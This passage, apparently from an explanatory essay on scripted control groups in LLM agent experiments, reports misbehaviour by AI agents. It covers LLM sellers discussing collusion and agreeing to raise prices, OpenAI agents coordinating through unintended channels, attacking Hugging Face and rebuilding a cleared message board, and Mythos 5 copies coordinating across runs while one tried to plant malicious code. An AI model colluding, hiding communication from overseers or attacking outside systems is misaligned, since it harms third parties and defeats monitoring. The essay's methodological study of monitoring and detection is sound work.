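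They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with English and Portuguese prompts, and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 with Portuguese ones. Some prompts also encouraged the sellers to explore different prices, and some of those sellers could chat. The table gives the two sellers' median prices and, in brackets, the profit index calculated from their average profits.

| Sellers | Basic prompt | Encouraged to explore | Encouraged to explore, with chat |
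|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | $6.80 and $6.20 (−0.06) | $7.30 and $7.30 (0.43) | $6.79 and $6.82 (−0.29) |
| Gemini, Portuguese | $7.10 and $7.00 (0.74) | $8.30 and $8.30 (0.89) | $4.95 and $5.44 (−1.18) |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.49 and $7.36 (0.56) | $7.01 and $8.90 (0.28) | $7.02 and $7.21 (−0.25) |

Neves and Bussmann conclude that prices were above the competitive level in all scenarios and treat this as tacit collusion, but their own figures do not fully support this. The Portuguese-speaking Gemini sellers with chat had median prices below $6. All three pairs with chat earned less than competitive profit, even though the English-speaking pair discussed collusion and agreed to raise prices in steps of 5 to 10 cents. The chat logs are still worrying because they show what the models will discuss.

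The study had no scripted sellers. Two scripted short-sighted best responders starting at $8 would drop to $6.50, $6.13 and $6.03 in the next three rounds and settle at $6. That would confirm that the market itself does not push competent sellers towards high prices. A random script would show that one of the study's measures, the share of rounds with prices above $6, can be high without any coordination. A script drawing random prices between $6 and $8 would score about 100%, while the English-speaking Gemini sellers scored 68% with the basic prompt.

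Neves and Bussmann also present "representative runs" instead of results from many runs, so the differences between languages could be due to chance. A basic run cost about $0.18 with Gemini and $1.51 with Sabiá-3, so the 28 runs per group from the earlier sample-size example would cost about $5 and $42. An authority could easily afford that many runs and should do them before using such a simulation to decide which real markets to investigate.

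### Work that no simple script can do

A script can replace an LLM seller because the job is essentially choosing a number. No simple script can fix an unfamiliar fault in a large program or plan a research project, so such work has no like-for-like scripted control. If an LLM coding agent reads 200 files and a script reads ten before failing, the difference mostly shows that the script could not do the job.

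Scripts can still cover parts of the work. A script that runs the same software tests every hour can show whether the computing environment has changed, and scripted file transfers can show how often a monitor raises false alarms over routine activity. Researchers can also use a control that needs no script by removing the agents' means of communication, as in the shared-notes experiment.

Two incidents in 2026 involved this kind of open-ended work. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated through channels OpenAI had not intended and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs while one tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

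A scripted comparison would probably not have revealed the contact between agents sooner than well-monitored logs. The agents should have been working independently, so any contact was unexpected, even without a control group for comparison. In the OpenAI case, the company had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for the tests. It also cleared the agents' message board once without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again. Comparing the agents with scripts would still have required someone to collect and examine the same kind of logs.

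Comparing the agents with one another might not have helped either. Anderson warns that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same, so no single agent would stand out.

Scripts could have been more useful before the tests began. A researcher can put one script in each of two supposedly separate runs, have the first save a random number, and have the second search for it. If the second script finds the number, the runs are not separate, and the researcher can fix this before any LLM agent starts work. However, the check covers only the places the programmer thinks to search, and LLM agents may find others, so the tests would still need monitoring switched on, with an automatic alarm for any contact between runs.
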